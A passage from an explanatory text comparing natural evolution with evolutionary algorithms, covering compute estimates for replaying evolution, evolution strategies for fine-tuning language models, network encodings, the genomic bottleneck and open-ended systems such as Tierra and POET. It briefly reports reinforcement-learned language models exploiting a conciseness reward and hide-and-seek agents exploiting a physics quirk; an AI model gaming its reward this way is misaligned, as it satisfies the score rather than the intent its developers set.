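where k is 1 without sex and 2 with it, and C measures how unequal the individuals' expected numbers of offspring are. If half the population can expect two offspring each and the other half none, C is 1 bit. Earlier limits, from Kimura and later from Robert Worden, were lower by a factor of N because they left out chance. The higher limit is within reach only when selection on each gene is weak. Strong selection gains more information in total but far less for each unit of C.

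With N = 10,000, k = 2 and a modest C of 0.03, the upper limit is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a million generations would be enough to specify a tenth of the human genome. Hledík and colleagues think this probably didn't happen, because some selection was surely strong and some of it later reversed.

Over the 240,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees, 600 bits per generation would add up to about 18 megabytes, and one bit per generation to 30 kilobytes. The whole genome could hold 750 megabytes. If these numbers are roughly right, the inherited changes that selection made in turning an ape's brain into a human one would fit in a small computer file.

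### The cost of repeating evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat the evolution of nervous systems with an evolutionary algorithm. They counted neurons rather than animals, because a program would probably have to simulate each animal's brain to find out how well it performs. Their estimate has four steps:

1. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive today. With 10⁵ neurons each, the number in a fruit fly, they have 10²⁴ neurons.
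2. Multiplying by ten allows for other animals, from small crustaceans to mammals, and gives 10²⁵. (All the people alive before farming had fewer than 10¹⁸.)
3. The program has to run a billion years of evolution in one year, so every second of computing must cover a billion seconds in the life of each neuron. That makes 10³⁴ neuron-seconds per second.
4. The last factor is the number of operations needed to simulate one neuron for one second, which depends on the level of detail.

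| Model of a neuron | Operations per simulated second | Operations per second for the whole run | Total after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons simulated together | about 1 | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Very simple | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic (Hodgkin–Huxley) | 1,200,000 | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Several compartments per neuron | about 10¹⁰ | 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The top agrees with their inputs, but the bottom should be 10³⁴, because 10³¹ would require simulating a neuron with only a thousandth of an operation per second. The correction strengthens their argument that even a century of Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power per chip, would not make computers fast enough. The fastest computer in 2012 performed 10¹⁶ operations per second. At the rate of progress they assume, a factor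 of ten every 6.7 years, a century would bring that to about 10³¹, which is almost exactly their printed minimum but a thousand times below the corrected one.

A later and better-known estimate is a total rather than a rate. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed it as the "evolution anchor" in a report on when transformative AI might arrive. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was like a nematode, a tiny worm, and performed 10⁴ operations per second, that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, and that 10¹⁶ seconds have passed since the first neurons:

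10⁴ × 10²¹ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations

The two estimates agree well at the low end. Both give 10²⁵ operations for every second of evolutionary time, and Shulman and Bostrom's total is three times higher only because they allow more time. The estimates no longer agree if a neuron requires 1,000 operations per second instead of one. Cotra gave the anchor only 10 per cent of the weight in the final forecast and treated it as roughly an upper bound.

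Real training runs are far smaller. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks them, lists xAI's Grok 4 (2025) as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Developers often keep their figures secret, so the true record may be higher. In *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10²⁷ operations before June 2027. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to August 2026 and finds that training compute is still growing exponentially.

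Cotra's total is about 2 × 10¹⁴ times the computation used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 20 years. Such fast growth is unlikely to last that long, because spending has to grow along with the chips.

According to Lee (2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*), the largest data centre of December 2025 could complete more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. If each run takes somewhat more than 10²⁵ operations, the data centre performs about 10²⁰ operations per second. Replaying evolution in a year would require 10³⁴ operations per second.

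### What would lower or raise the estimates

Most of the computation in these totals had little to do with intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much selection went into contests between immune systems and parasites, and that the same lethal mutations keep arising and dying out. A capacity to learn also has little time to benefit animals that usually die young. A programmer could reward intelligence directly, with gradually harder tests, and leave out problems such as how cells obtain energy. Shulman and Bostrom think this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and see no good way to decide which.

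With very simple neurons, the total is about 18 factors of ten above Grok 4's run. A saving of 5 factors of ten, the low end of the range, would still leave it about 13 above. A saving of 25, the high end, would reduce the total to about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single modern graphics card could perform within weeks. Given the record of evolutionary algorithms, savings that large are hard to believe, at least with any method people have tried.

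The amount of computation also depends heavily on where the replay starts. Simulating only the human line since the split from chimpanzees, with 10¹⁸ neurons at 1,000 operations per second each, would take about 2 × 10³⁵ operations, roughly a billionth of the figure for all animals. But the program would have to start with a working ape brain, and nobody knows how to write one.

Sempere, by contrast, objects that the estimate is too low because a replay of evolution needs a world as well as neurons. A brain does nothing useful without something to perceive and act on. He suggests a range of possible worlds, from one like the computer game Minecraft, which takes around 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second, to a planet with a realistic atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, calculate that running one Minecraft-like world for the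 whole of evolutionary time would add 5 × 10²⁷ operations, which is negligible compared with 10⁴¹.

But a single such world could not hold 10²¹ worms. If every worm needed its own, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁸ operations. Simulating the world takes as much computation as simulating the brains once each animal's share of the world reaches 10⁴ operations per second, so the total depends on how many animals can share a world and how much detail they need. Ahuja and Schmidt also list a much larger estimate of 10⁶⁰ operations for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. They spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest world in which intelligence might evolve, then gave up. They also doubted that the result would still be an anchor, since it would rest on a guess about what evolution could have managed with rather than what it used.

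Shulman and Bostrom doubt that realism matters much, since an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning might well produce intelligence faster than a copy of nature. In the forum discussion of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, one reader similarly imagines AI systems playing fairly simple games for an enormously long time. This is plausible, but the designer would have to supply the challenges that arose on their own in nature, and evolving systems can exploit a simple world, as Krcah's toppling poles did.

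Ege Erdil avoided counting neurons by calculating how many operations the energy Earth has received from the Sun could have powered. At the theoretical minimum energy per operation, the result was 10⁴⁵. Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of the human brain instead and got 6 × 10⁴⁰, or 2 × 10⁴⁰ with the efficiency of the whole body. Both figures are meant as upper limits, yet they fall slightly below Cotra's estimate of what animals actually computed. The inputs are too rough for a factor of five to matter much.

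All these figures are based on the assumption that one planet's worth of evolution is enough to produce general intelligence. If it arose on Earth by luck, a program might have to repeat the process many times.

### Evolution strategies on language models

One inefficiency Shulman and Bostrom list is that natural selection makes no use of similarities between the effects of different mutations. Evolution strategies do use these similarities, by combining the scores of all the candidates, including the bad ones, to estimate the direction in which scores rise.

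Each update moves a model's weights θ by the average of the copies' random noise ε, weighted by their scores R. Divided by σ, a small number that scales the noise, that average estimates the slope of J, the average score over all possible noisy copies:

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) · average of R(θ + σε) · ε

In the earlier example with one weight, the weight w is 3, the error is (w − 5)², and the score is minus the error. With σ = 0.1 and noise of +1 and −1, the copies have weights of 3.1 and 2.9 and score −3.61 and −4.41. The average of score times noise is (−3.61 + 4.41)/2 = 0.4, and dividing by 0.1 gives 4. This is exactly the slope of the score at w = 3, and the program found it without using calculus.

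When a model has a billion weights, each copy differs in all of them at once, so its score reflects a mixture of helpful and harmful changes. Averaging over more copies makes the estimate less noisy. Earlier programs used 10,000 copies or more for models with at most a few million weights, so it was surprising that Qiu and colleagues' method worked with 30. It beat the best gradient-based reinforcement learning method on all seven models tested. Its lead on the number puzzle ranged from 2.3 percentage points, on a model with 1 billion weights, to 28. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, went from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent correct, while reinforcement learning got it only to 0.5. Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for their own method on every model but tuned the reinforcement learning separately for each.

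They also trained models to give concise answers. Reinforcement learning tended to exploit the reward unless they added a penalty, but the evolution strategy did not. They argue that an evolution strategy improves the average score of a group of models with similar weights, and a trick that works only for one exact setting of the weights raises that average very little.

Even 30 copies may be more than necessary. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, noticed that other researchers had succeeded with a single noisy sample per step when the reward was a finely graded measure of prediction error, but that about 30 were often necessary when each answer counted as right or wrong. Right-or-wrong scores can leave two copies tied, and a tie gives no direction. If two copies each have an even chance of answering a question correctly,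 independently of each other, they tie half the time on one question and 18 per cent of the time on ten. Copies of the same model tend to get the same questions right, so real ties are more common.

The usual practice of rescaling scores makes this problem worse. With only two copies, rescaling turns even a tiny difference into +1 and −1, so a lucky answer on one question moves the weights as far as a real improvement. When Cho and Han turned rescaling off, two copies were enough to improve models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on school mathematics problems and on sorting questions by type. With rescaling on, the same models got worse or collapsed. Cho and Han claim that some of the failures blamed on small populations came from how the scores were processed, but they don't claim that two copies are always enough.

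*Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) compares models trained with evolution strategies and with reinforcement learning on mathematics. It looks at a different measure, solution coverage, which is how often at least one of several attempts at a problem succeeds. The paper presents evolution strategies as a way to improve coverage.

A population of 30 or even two can work here because the program uses the copies to measure a slope, not to breed. It then discards them and adjusts the one model they all came from, so a useful change cannot die out with its carrier, as a mutation in a wolf can.

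## How variation arises in genomes and in algorithms

When Qiu and colleagues add noise to a language model, each random number changes one weight. A mutation in a wolf changes a letter of DNA, and it has an effect only through the growth of the whole animal. No letter of DNA stands for a connection in the wolf's brain or for the length of its legs.

### From DNA to a body

Cells translate some stretches of DNA into proteins by a fixed code, so a gene is a kind of blueprint for a protein. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) explains why the whole genome is not a blueprint for the animal, though people often call it one. Each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building, but no part of the genome corresponds to a body part such as a paw. A blueprint shows the finished building but not how to build it. It also fixes the details, whereas genetically identical animals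 differ even when raised in nearly identical conditions.

Proteins form a body through gene regulation, the control of which genes are active, in which cells and how strongly. Some proteins attach to particular stretches of DNA and raise or lower the activity of nearby genes. The bacterium *E. coli* switches on its genes for digesting lactose only when lactose is present and glucose is absent. Most regulation is less clear-cut, and gene activity varies by degrees and fluctuates at random. Many genes also make proteins that regulate other genes, which links them into large networks. As an embryo's cells divide and exchange signals, they settle into different types, such as muscle and nerve, although they carry the same DNA. Physics also shapes the body, so the genome does not have to specify how proteins fold or how membranes stretch.

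Most traits depend on many genetic variants with tiny effects, and most variants affect several traits. Breeders still regularly change one trait without disturbing the rest. According to Mitchell and Cheney, breeding builds up combinations of variants that all push the chosen trait in the same direction, while the averages of other traits stay the same. They call the genome a compressed description of the organism, which development expands into a slightly different individual each time.

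### Direct encodings and NEAT

Most evolutionary algorithms skip development and use a direct encoding, in which each part of the genotype specifies one part of the solution. The genotype of a neural network, for example, is a list of its weights. This is easy to program and understand, but the list grows quickly with the number of neurons. If every neuron connects to every other, a network of 1,000 neurons has about a million weights, and evolution has to find each one separately.

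Crossover can also break a working solution when two neural networks arrange the same parts in different orders. Suppose a network needs its three inner neurons to do three different jobs, A, B and C, and another network does the same jobs in the order C, B, A. A child that takes its first neuron from the second network and the other two from the first gets C, B, C and loses A. With ten inner neurons, the same solution can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders.

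NEAT avoids most of this damage with a numbering system. Stanley and Miikkulainen modelled it on biology in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002). Before *E. coli* exchanges DNA, a protein lines up the matching genes. NEAT gives every new neuron or connection a number when it first appears, and descendants inherit the number. If one parent has genes 1, 2, 3 and 5 and the other has 1, 2, 3 and 4, the program can match the first three and recognize the other two as separate additions.

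NEAT starts with networks that have no inner neurons and adds structure by mutation, so the early search involves few weights. A new neuron usually makes a network worse at first because its weights have not had time to adjust. New structures therefore need protection, which NEAT provides by grouping similar networks into species. On a standard test, balancing poles on a moving cart, NEAT was five times as fast as the best method with a fixed structure.

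NEAT's genotype can grow, but the encoding is still direct. Stanley and Miikkulainen decided against an indirect encoding, in which the genotype holds rules for building the network, arguing that such rules can steer the search towards poor designs in ways that nobody understands well enough to prevent. One of the other methods they tested, Cellular Encoding, grows a network from a single cell by a program of cell divisions. It resembles biology much more closely than NEAT does, but NEAT was 25 times as fast.

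### HyperNEAT and indirect encodings

Stanley later took up indirect encoding himself. In HyperNEAT, every neuron has a position in space, and a small formula computes the weight between any two neurons from their coordinates:

w = f(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

NEAT evolves the formula f, which is itself a small network of simple mathematical functions. Some of these functions produce symmetry, and others, such as sine, produce repetition.

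In a simplified case, the neurons lie along a line and the formula is w = exp(−d²), where w is the weight of the connection between two neurons and d is the distance between them. The weight is 1 for neurons at the same position, 0.37 for neurons one unit apart, and 0.02 for neurons two units apart. This formula sets all one million weights between two layers of 1,000 neurons each. If a mutation replaces d with d/2, the weight rises to 0.78 at one unit and 0.37 at two units throughout the network. Under a direct encoding, the same change would take a separate mutation for almost every weight.

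Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci (2009) used the method in *A Hypercube-Based Encoding* to evolve networks with more than eight million connections. The same formula can fill in a larger network without further evolution, since it only needs the new neurons' coordinates.

This helps most when the problem has a regular layout. In checkers, a piece moves the same way wherever it stands, but a directly encoded network must learn about each square separately. Gauci and Stanley (2010), in *Autonomous Evolution of Topographic Regularities in Artificial Neural Networks*, evolved networks to beat one fixed checkers program and then tested them against altered versions of it. HyperNEAT's networks coped better with these than directly encoded ones did. Among the networks that had beaten the original program, those that coped best had smooth connection patterns, while less adaptable ones had jagged patterns.

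Miikkulainen and Forrest cite several comparisons and conclude that, despite such successes, indirect encodings often perform no better than direct ones. They suspect that the encodings tried so far are too simple, with few ways for genes to interact and little influence from the environment. They may be right, but this remains a guess until someone builds a richer encoding that performs better. For now, the comparisons do not show that adding development to an algorithm would bring it much closer to what natural selection achieved.

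### The genomic bottleneck

Natural selection had no choice about using an indirect encoding for large brains. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares the size of the human genome with the information needed to list every connection in a human brain:

1. At 2 bits for each of its 3 × 10⁹ letters, the genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits.
2. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses (connections) each, or 10¹⁴ synapses.
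3. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is slightly more than 10¹¹.
4. Listing the target of every synapse therefore takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

The list is about 600,000 times too long to fit in the genome, even if the genome specified nothing else. Zador rounds this up to "six orders of magnitude" and calls it the genomic bottleneck. *Lost in translation* uses a more cautious estimate of one bit per synapse, but the brain still needs about 17,000 times as much information as the genome can hold.

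Small animals do not face this limit. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a complete table of their connections would take about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome holds about 200 million bits. Its wiring is in fact largely the same from one individual to the next.

So people can inherit rules for growing brain connections and ways of adjusting them later, but not the individual connections themselves. *Lost in translation* infers that much of the brain's working structure must differ between people. Miikkulainen (2026), in *What Can Neuroevolution Tell Us About Biological Evolution?*, infers from the small number of human genes, about 24,000, that much of the brain's complexity must be learned.

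The bottleneck limits how many independent details an animal can inherit, but not how much of its behaviour is inborn. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size without learning, and chance events during growth can supply details that an animal neither inherits nor learns. Zador thinks most animal behaviour is inborn. Closely related species of deer mice, for example, dig burrows of very different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

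A change to one rule can affect billions of connections, which also makes it less surprising that selection could turn an ape's brain into a human one with so little new information (between 30 kilobytes and 18 megabytes, on the rough figures given earlier). Zador adds that there is no evidence that the human brain uses any basic principle that a mouse's lacks, and that much of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, may consist of copies of one basic circuit.

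### Squeezing networks through a small genome

A grid is easy to describe but not very useful. Shuvaev and colleagues used two networks to test whether short rules can produce a brain that does something difficult. The larger network performs a task. The smaller one, which serves as its genome, receives labels for two neurons and outputs the weight between them, much as in HyperNEAT. They trained the large network for a while, trained the small one to reproduce its weights, rebuilt the large one from the small one, and repeated the cycle hundreds of times.

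One task was to recognize handwritten digits. The large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and, with ordinary training, got 98 per cent of the digits right.

| Size of the genome | Compression | Correct before any further training |
|---|---|---|
| No genome, random weights | – | 10% |
| 613 numbers | 1,038-fold | 79% |
| 1,973 numbers | 322-fold | 94% |

When the researchers shuffled the weights that the genome had produced, the score fell back to 10 per cent. The genome must therefore have encoded which connections should be strong, not just the mix of strong and weak ones.

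They had also hoped that a small genome would keep only generally useful features and so help with new tasks, but a network built from the digit genome learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights. Results were better with a deeper network trained on colour photographs of things such as cats and aeroplanes. A new network learning to read house numbers benefited as much from this network's genome, compressed 92-fold, as from a copy of all the original weights. When only the first layer was carried over, the new network learned faster from the compressed version than from the copy, reaching 50 per cent correct after 3.2 rounds of training instead of 4.8. Carrying over the last layers, which were more specific to the photographs, slowed learning.

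In another test, a simulated cheetah had to run as fast as possible. With ordinary training, it often learned to tumble or slide on its back. Cheetahs that started from a compressed genome ran normally, perhaps because running is easier to describe in a few rules than tumbling or sliding. They also adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half.

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, applied the idea to networks made of repeated modules. The networks read a string of ones and zeros and had to track, for instance, whether the last n digits contained an odd number of ones. Each increase in n added a module. Training the connections between modules directly required more trained weights with every added module, but a small generator network could produce all the connections using a nearly constant number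 of trained weights. In networks with small modules, the generated connections also withstood random damage better than the directly trained ones.

These experiments show that short descriptions of capable networks exist, but not that mutation and selection would find them, because both teams used gradient descent. Shuvaev and colleagues also fed what the large network had learned back into its genome, which animals cannot do. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say they did it for efficiency.

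### Changes that make no difference

Evolvability is the capacity to produce inherited variation that selection can act on. Neutral mutations, which leave fitness unchanged, can contribute to it by leading a population to genotypes it could not otherwise reach.

In a simple example, a genotype has two bits. Both 00 and 01 produce the same body, 11 produces a better one, and 10 is fatal. A population of 00s can jump straight to 11 only if both bits change at once, which is very rare. But a change from 00 to 01 doesn't affect the body, so 01 may become common through drift, and then one more mutation produces 11. In a real genome, chains of equivalent genotypes can be very long, and different points along them are one mutation away from different new forms.

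Ordinary software also has many neutral mutations. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) randomly copied, deleted or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs, changing only code that the programs' tests ran. On average, 36.8 per cent of the altered versions still passed every test, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2 per cent. Miikkulainen and Forrest give a range of 30 to 40 per cent across several such studies. Schulte and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30 per cent of mutations in humans and their close relatives are effectively neutral, although the two measures are not strictly comparable.

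Weak tests are probably part of the explanation, since they miss real damage, but small sorting programs whose tests covered every instruction still averaged 26.7 per cent. The researchers also examined 35 neutral variants of one sorting program by hand, and all 35 sorted correctly. Some did redundant work, and others changed internal values that no longer mattered. There are usually many ways to write a correct program. A common sorting method, for instance, splits a list in two and can sort either part first.

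Small neutral changes can also accumulate. Starting from a sorting program of 175 instructions, Schulte and colleagues made 250 successive mutations, keeping only variants that still passed the tests. The resulting programs still sorted correctly and had become more tolerant of further mutations.

The same team then tested whether neutral variants could be useful. They planted a bug in each of 11 programs and hid the test that would reveal it. For each program they generated 5,000 variants that were neutral in the sense that they passed the remaining tests. In 8 of the 11 programs, at least one variant also passed the hidden test, which means that a mutation had repaired the bug even though the hidden test was not used to select the variants.

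Neutral changes do not always help. Schulte and colleagues mention a study of evolving robot controllers in which neutral periods did not measurably increase evolvability. Robustness can also restrict later evolution, as the biologist Steve Frank argued at a workshop described in *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021). Warm-blooded animals keep a steady temperature, so their proteins no longer have to work in both heat and cold, and selection may favour more delicate proteins that take fewer resources to make. Once that happens, the animals can hardly give up temperature control.

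Evolvability can itself arise as a side effect of selecting for something else. Miikkulainen describes a 2013 experiment by Jeff Clune and colleagues in which networks evolved to detect objects on the left and right of a simple eye. When the researchers also rewarded short wiring, the networks split into separate modules for the two sides, performed better and adapted faster to new tasks.

### Language models as a source of mutations

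A random edit to a program has no connection with what the program is for. Since the early 2020s, several systems have replaced random edits with suggestions from a language model that has learned from large amounts of human-written text and code. One of the best known is FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, described in a January 2024 issue of *Nature*. Google DeepMind followed it with AlphaEvolve in 2025. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) sets out AlphaEvolve's loop:

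1. Keep a population of candidate programs.
2. Ask a language model to alter or improve some of them.
3. Run the new programs and score them.
4. Use the best ones as starting points for the next round.

The language model does not change during the search. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) says that asking the model for a finished solution usually works less well, because many of its programs look plausible but fail when run, and because new algorithms rarely come in one step.

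FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions in each dimension, chosen so that no three lie on a line (lines can wrap around the edges). In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512. People wrote the program that adds points one at a time and the evaluator that checks for lines and counts the points. The language model wrote only the rule for which points to try first.

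A person has to write such an evaluator for every problem, and often has to supply much else. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to find programs that imitate how players behave in repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. They fixed the programs' inputs and outputs, allowed at most ten adjustable numbers, and supplied a starting program that played each move equally often. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to improve probes, small programs that check a language model's internal activity for signs of particular content. Over a run of about 2,500 candidates, AlphaEvolve turned a simple probe into a much more elaborate one. The paper recommends such systems for problems where the goal is to improve one or a few numbers, but warns that building a good environment for the search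 takes a lot of work.

Later systems give the language model more to do. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), each of several separate populations has its own AI agent, which designs and runs experiments on a program before submitting the next version for scoring. On two tasks that involved designing problem-solving rules, this system produced better programs than an otherwise identical one without experiments. It also needed to score far fewer candidates, though the total cost was similar. Turing had hoped that human experimenters would outpace natural evolution in much the same way.

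### Whether the search is still blind

Biologists call mutation blind because a mutation is no more likely to occur when it would be useful. But Mitchell and Cheney point out that development makes some bodies much more likely to arise than others, and past selection shaped the rules of development. A mutation to one of those rules can lengthen all four legs at once, which is more likely to work than four random changes. Selection therefore has some indirect influence on later variation, even though DNA contains no information about future conditions.

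A language model's suggestions are not blind in this sense, because the model is given the parent program and its score and has learned from human code which kinds of changes tend to work. It still makes many bad suggestions, so the system needs an evaluator. Random edits can also draw on human knowledge, so the difference is one of degree. In work by Schulte and colleagues, the mutations that repaired bugs only rearranged code that programmers had already written.

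Informed variation seems to help. On twelve problems that required finding the equation behind a set of data, Peng and colleagues' system recovered the correct form more often than genetic programming, whose variation is random. But such a search begins with knowledge that took human intelligence to produce, so if AlphaEvolve or a successor evolved a generally intelligent program, that would be weak evidence that blind variation could have done the same.

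## Changing environments and open-ended evolution

Further searching achieves nothing once AlphaEvolve has found a program with the best possible score, or once Carr's algorithm has found a string of all ones. Animals have no final score to reach, partly because many of their problems come from other living things, which are also evolving. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of leaves high in a tree, which are food for any animal that can reach them. Giraffes and caterpillars evolved very different ways to reach them. Lions in turn eat giraffes, and birds eat caterpillars.

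### What counts as open-ended

Open-endedness is the capacity of a process to keep producing new and more complex forms. Researchers disagree about the exact definition. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) compares three definitions and adopts one by Hughes and colleagues, in which a system is open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable to an outside observer. Static on a television screen is always new, but it doesn't count because there is nothing in it to learn. One drawback of this definition is that whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. *TerraLingua* (2026) also argues that most definitions require researchers to decide beforehand what to measure, while an open-ended system may produce kinds of novelty that nobody expected.

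Miikkulainen and Forrest suggest judging whether evolution is open-ended by whether its innovations become building blocks for later ones. The citric acid cycle, a series of reactions that releases energy from food, easily meets this test because all cells that use oxygen depend on it and it made many other chemical pathways possible. Miikkulainen and Forrest also call the software-repair program GenProg open-ended because the programs it evolves can grow during a run. Growth is a weaker test, since bloat, the build-up of useless code, would also count.

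In niche construction, organisms change their surroundings in a way that alters how selection acts on them. A beaver dam turns a stream into a pond, where different traits are useful. In coevolution, each population is part of the environment that selects the other. If foxes become faster, rabbits that used to be fast enough no longer are. Both may become faster for thousands of generations while foxes catch the same share of rabbits, so a constant success rate doesn't mean that little has changed.

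In the major transitions of evolution, independent units became parts of a new kind of individual. Examples include the steps from replicating molecules to chromosomes, from single cells to animals and plants, and from solitary insects to colonies. The units form groups, take on different roles and lose the ability to reproduce on their own. A fish's muscle cells, for example, cannot leave its body and start a new lineage. A shoal of fish, however large, is not a new individual in this sense, because its members can still reproduce without it.

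### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra around 1990. Its organisms are short machine-code programs that share a block of computer memory and compete for space and processor time. Tierra has no fitness function. Programs that copy themselves before the system deletes them leave descendants, and random errors in the code create variation.

Ray wrote the first program, which has 80 instructions, by hand. Ray (1995) counts 48 of them as markers that do nothing by themselves but label places in the code, so that the program can find its own beginning and end. The program measures itself, reserves space for a copy, writes its instructions into that space, splits off the copy and starts on the next one.

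Shorter programs soon appeared, since they take less time to copy. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Some much larger programs also arose, one with more than 23,000 instructions, but they soon died out.

The programs also adapted to each other, because they were a main feature of one another's environment (Ray 1996, *Ecological Evolution*). Parasites evolved that had no copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Some hosts became immune. Others became hyper-parasites, and Ray (1995), in *hyper-parasites*, describes one. When a parasite runs this hyper-parasite's copying code, control jumps to the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop instead of returning to the parasite. The hyper-parasite also measures itself again after every copy, so the parasite's processor picks up the hyper-parasite's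 location and size and copies it from then on. Later, some programs evolved that could reproduce only in cooperative groups, which cheats then invaded.

Ray had programmed none of this, but Tierra eventually stopped producing anything new, as other digital evolution systems do, according to an encyclopedia-style entry from EPFL, a Swiss university. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) also reports that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau of complexity. The programming language did not impose this limit, because machine code can express any computation.

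Such a plateau is hard to measure. In 1992 Mark Bedau proposed statistics for detecting open-ended evolution, and Geb, an artificial world by Alastair Channon, later passed the strictest version of the test. But in *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) remark that anyone watching these worlds could see how far they were from nature. Creatures learned to chase each other or grow faster, and little else happened.

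### POET

Coevolution can run out of problems if the task never changes. Two programs that play Go against each other face better and better opponents, but every problem is still a position in Go. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) argue in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that such competition will never produce an AI that can write poetry or invent mathematics. Their program, POET, therefore generates the tasks as well.

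Each task is a two-dimensional obstacle course with gaps, stumps and rough ground. A small neural network controls a two-legged walker, which earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, and then repeats three operations:

1. Mutate courses on which the walker already scores at least 200, for example by widening the gaps. Keep new courses only if the walker scores between 50 and 300 on them, which excludes the hopeless and the trivial, and give priority to unusual ones.
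2. Improve the walker on each course with an evolution strategy.
3. Try walkers on one another's courses, and replace a course's own walker if a visitor does better.

Wang and colleagues took three hard courses that POET had generated and solved, each with one type of obstacle, and ran the same evolution strategy on them from scratch. It never scored above 39.6, and solving a course requires 230. The walkers learned to stop in front of an obstacle, because standing still lowers the score less than falling. Training on a series of courses that progressed gradually from flat ground to the target worked for some of the easier courses but not for the harder ones.

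Exchanging walkers between courses was essential. With exchanges turned off, POET solved no courses in the hardest category. One walker learned to shuffle along in a crouch on flat ground. A copy on a course with small stumps had to learn to stand up to get over them. POET then moved that copy back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349, while the crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training. Each run made about 19,000 attempts to replace a walker in this way, and about half succeeded.

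The first version could not continue forever because each obstacle had a maximum size. In the 2020 version, NEAT evolves a formula for the height of the ground at each point, much as in HyperNEAT, so the ground can take almost any shape. This version also has a new measure of a course's novelty, based on how the walkers rank on it. A walker that keeps one leg raised comes last on flat ground but may come first among tall stumps, so the stumps pose a new kind of problem.

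Wang and colleagues measured progress by counting the new courses that POET later solved and that were neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers produced so far. The count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds in the original version, but in the new version it was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000, although slightly more slowly after 30,000. They expect it to level off eventually, because there is a limit to what a walker with that body can cross. The walkers also tended to specialize in particular courses. The new version kept producing problems through 12 days of computing on 750 processor cores, but all of them involved walking from left to right.

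### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams played hide-and-seek. The game was fixed, but the players could use objects to change their surroundings. They were trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it earns more reward, rather than by evolution. But the two teams created problems for each other, as coevolving populations do.

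One to three hiders and one to three seekers share a space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Hiders gain a point at each moment they are all out of sight, and lose one if a seeker can see any of them. Seekers get the opposite score. The seekers cannot move for the first 40 per cent of each game, which gives the hiders time to prepare. Players can lock objects in place, but get no reward for touching them.

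| Strategy | Games played before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | – |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes | about 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters | about 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps far away | about 110 million |
| Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter | about 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes first | later |

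The researchers had expected locking the ramps to be the last strategy to emerge. Riding a box works only because a quirk in the simulation lets a player standing on a box push itself along and take the box with it. The rewards were a poor guide to these changes in strategy, since the hiders' reward continued to fall even after they had found the last defence.

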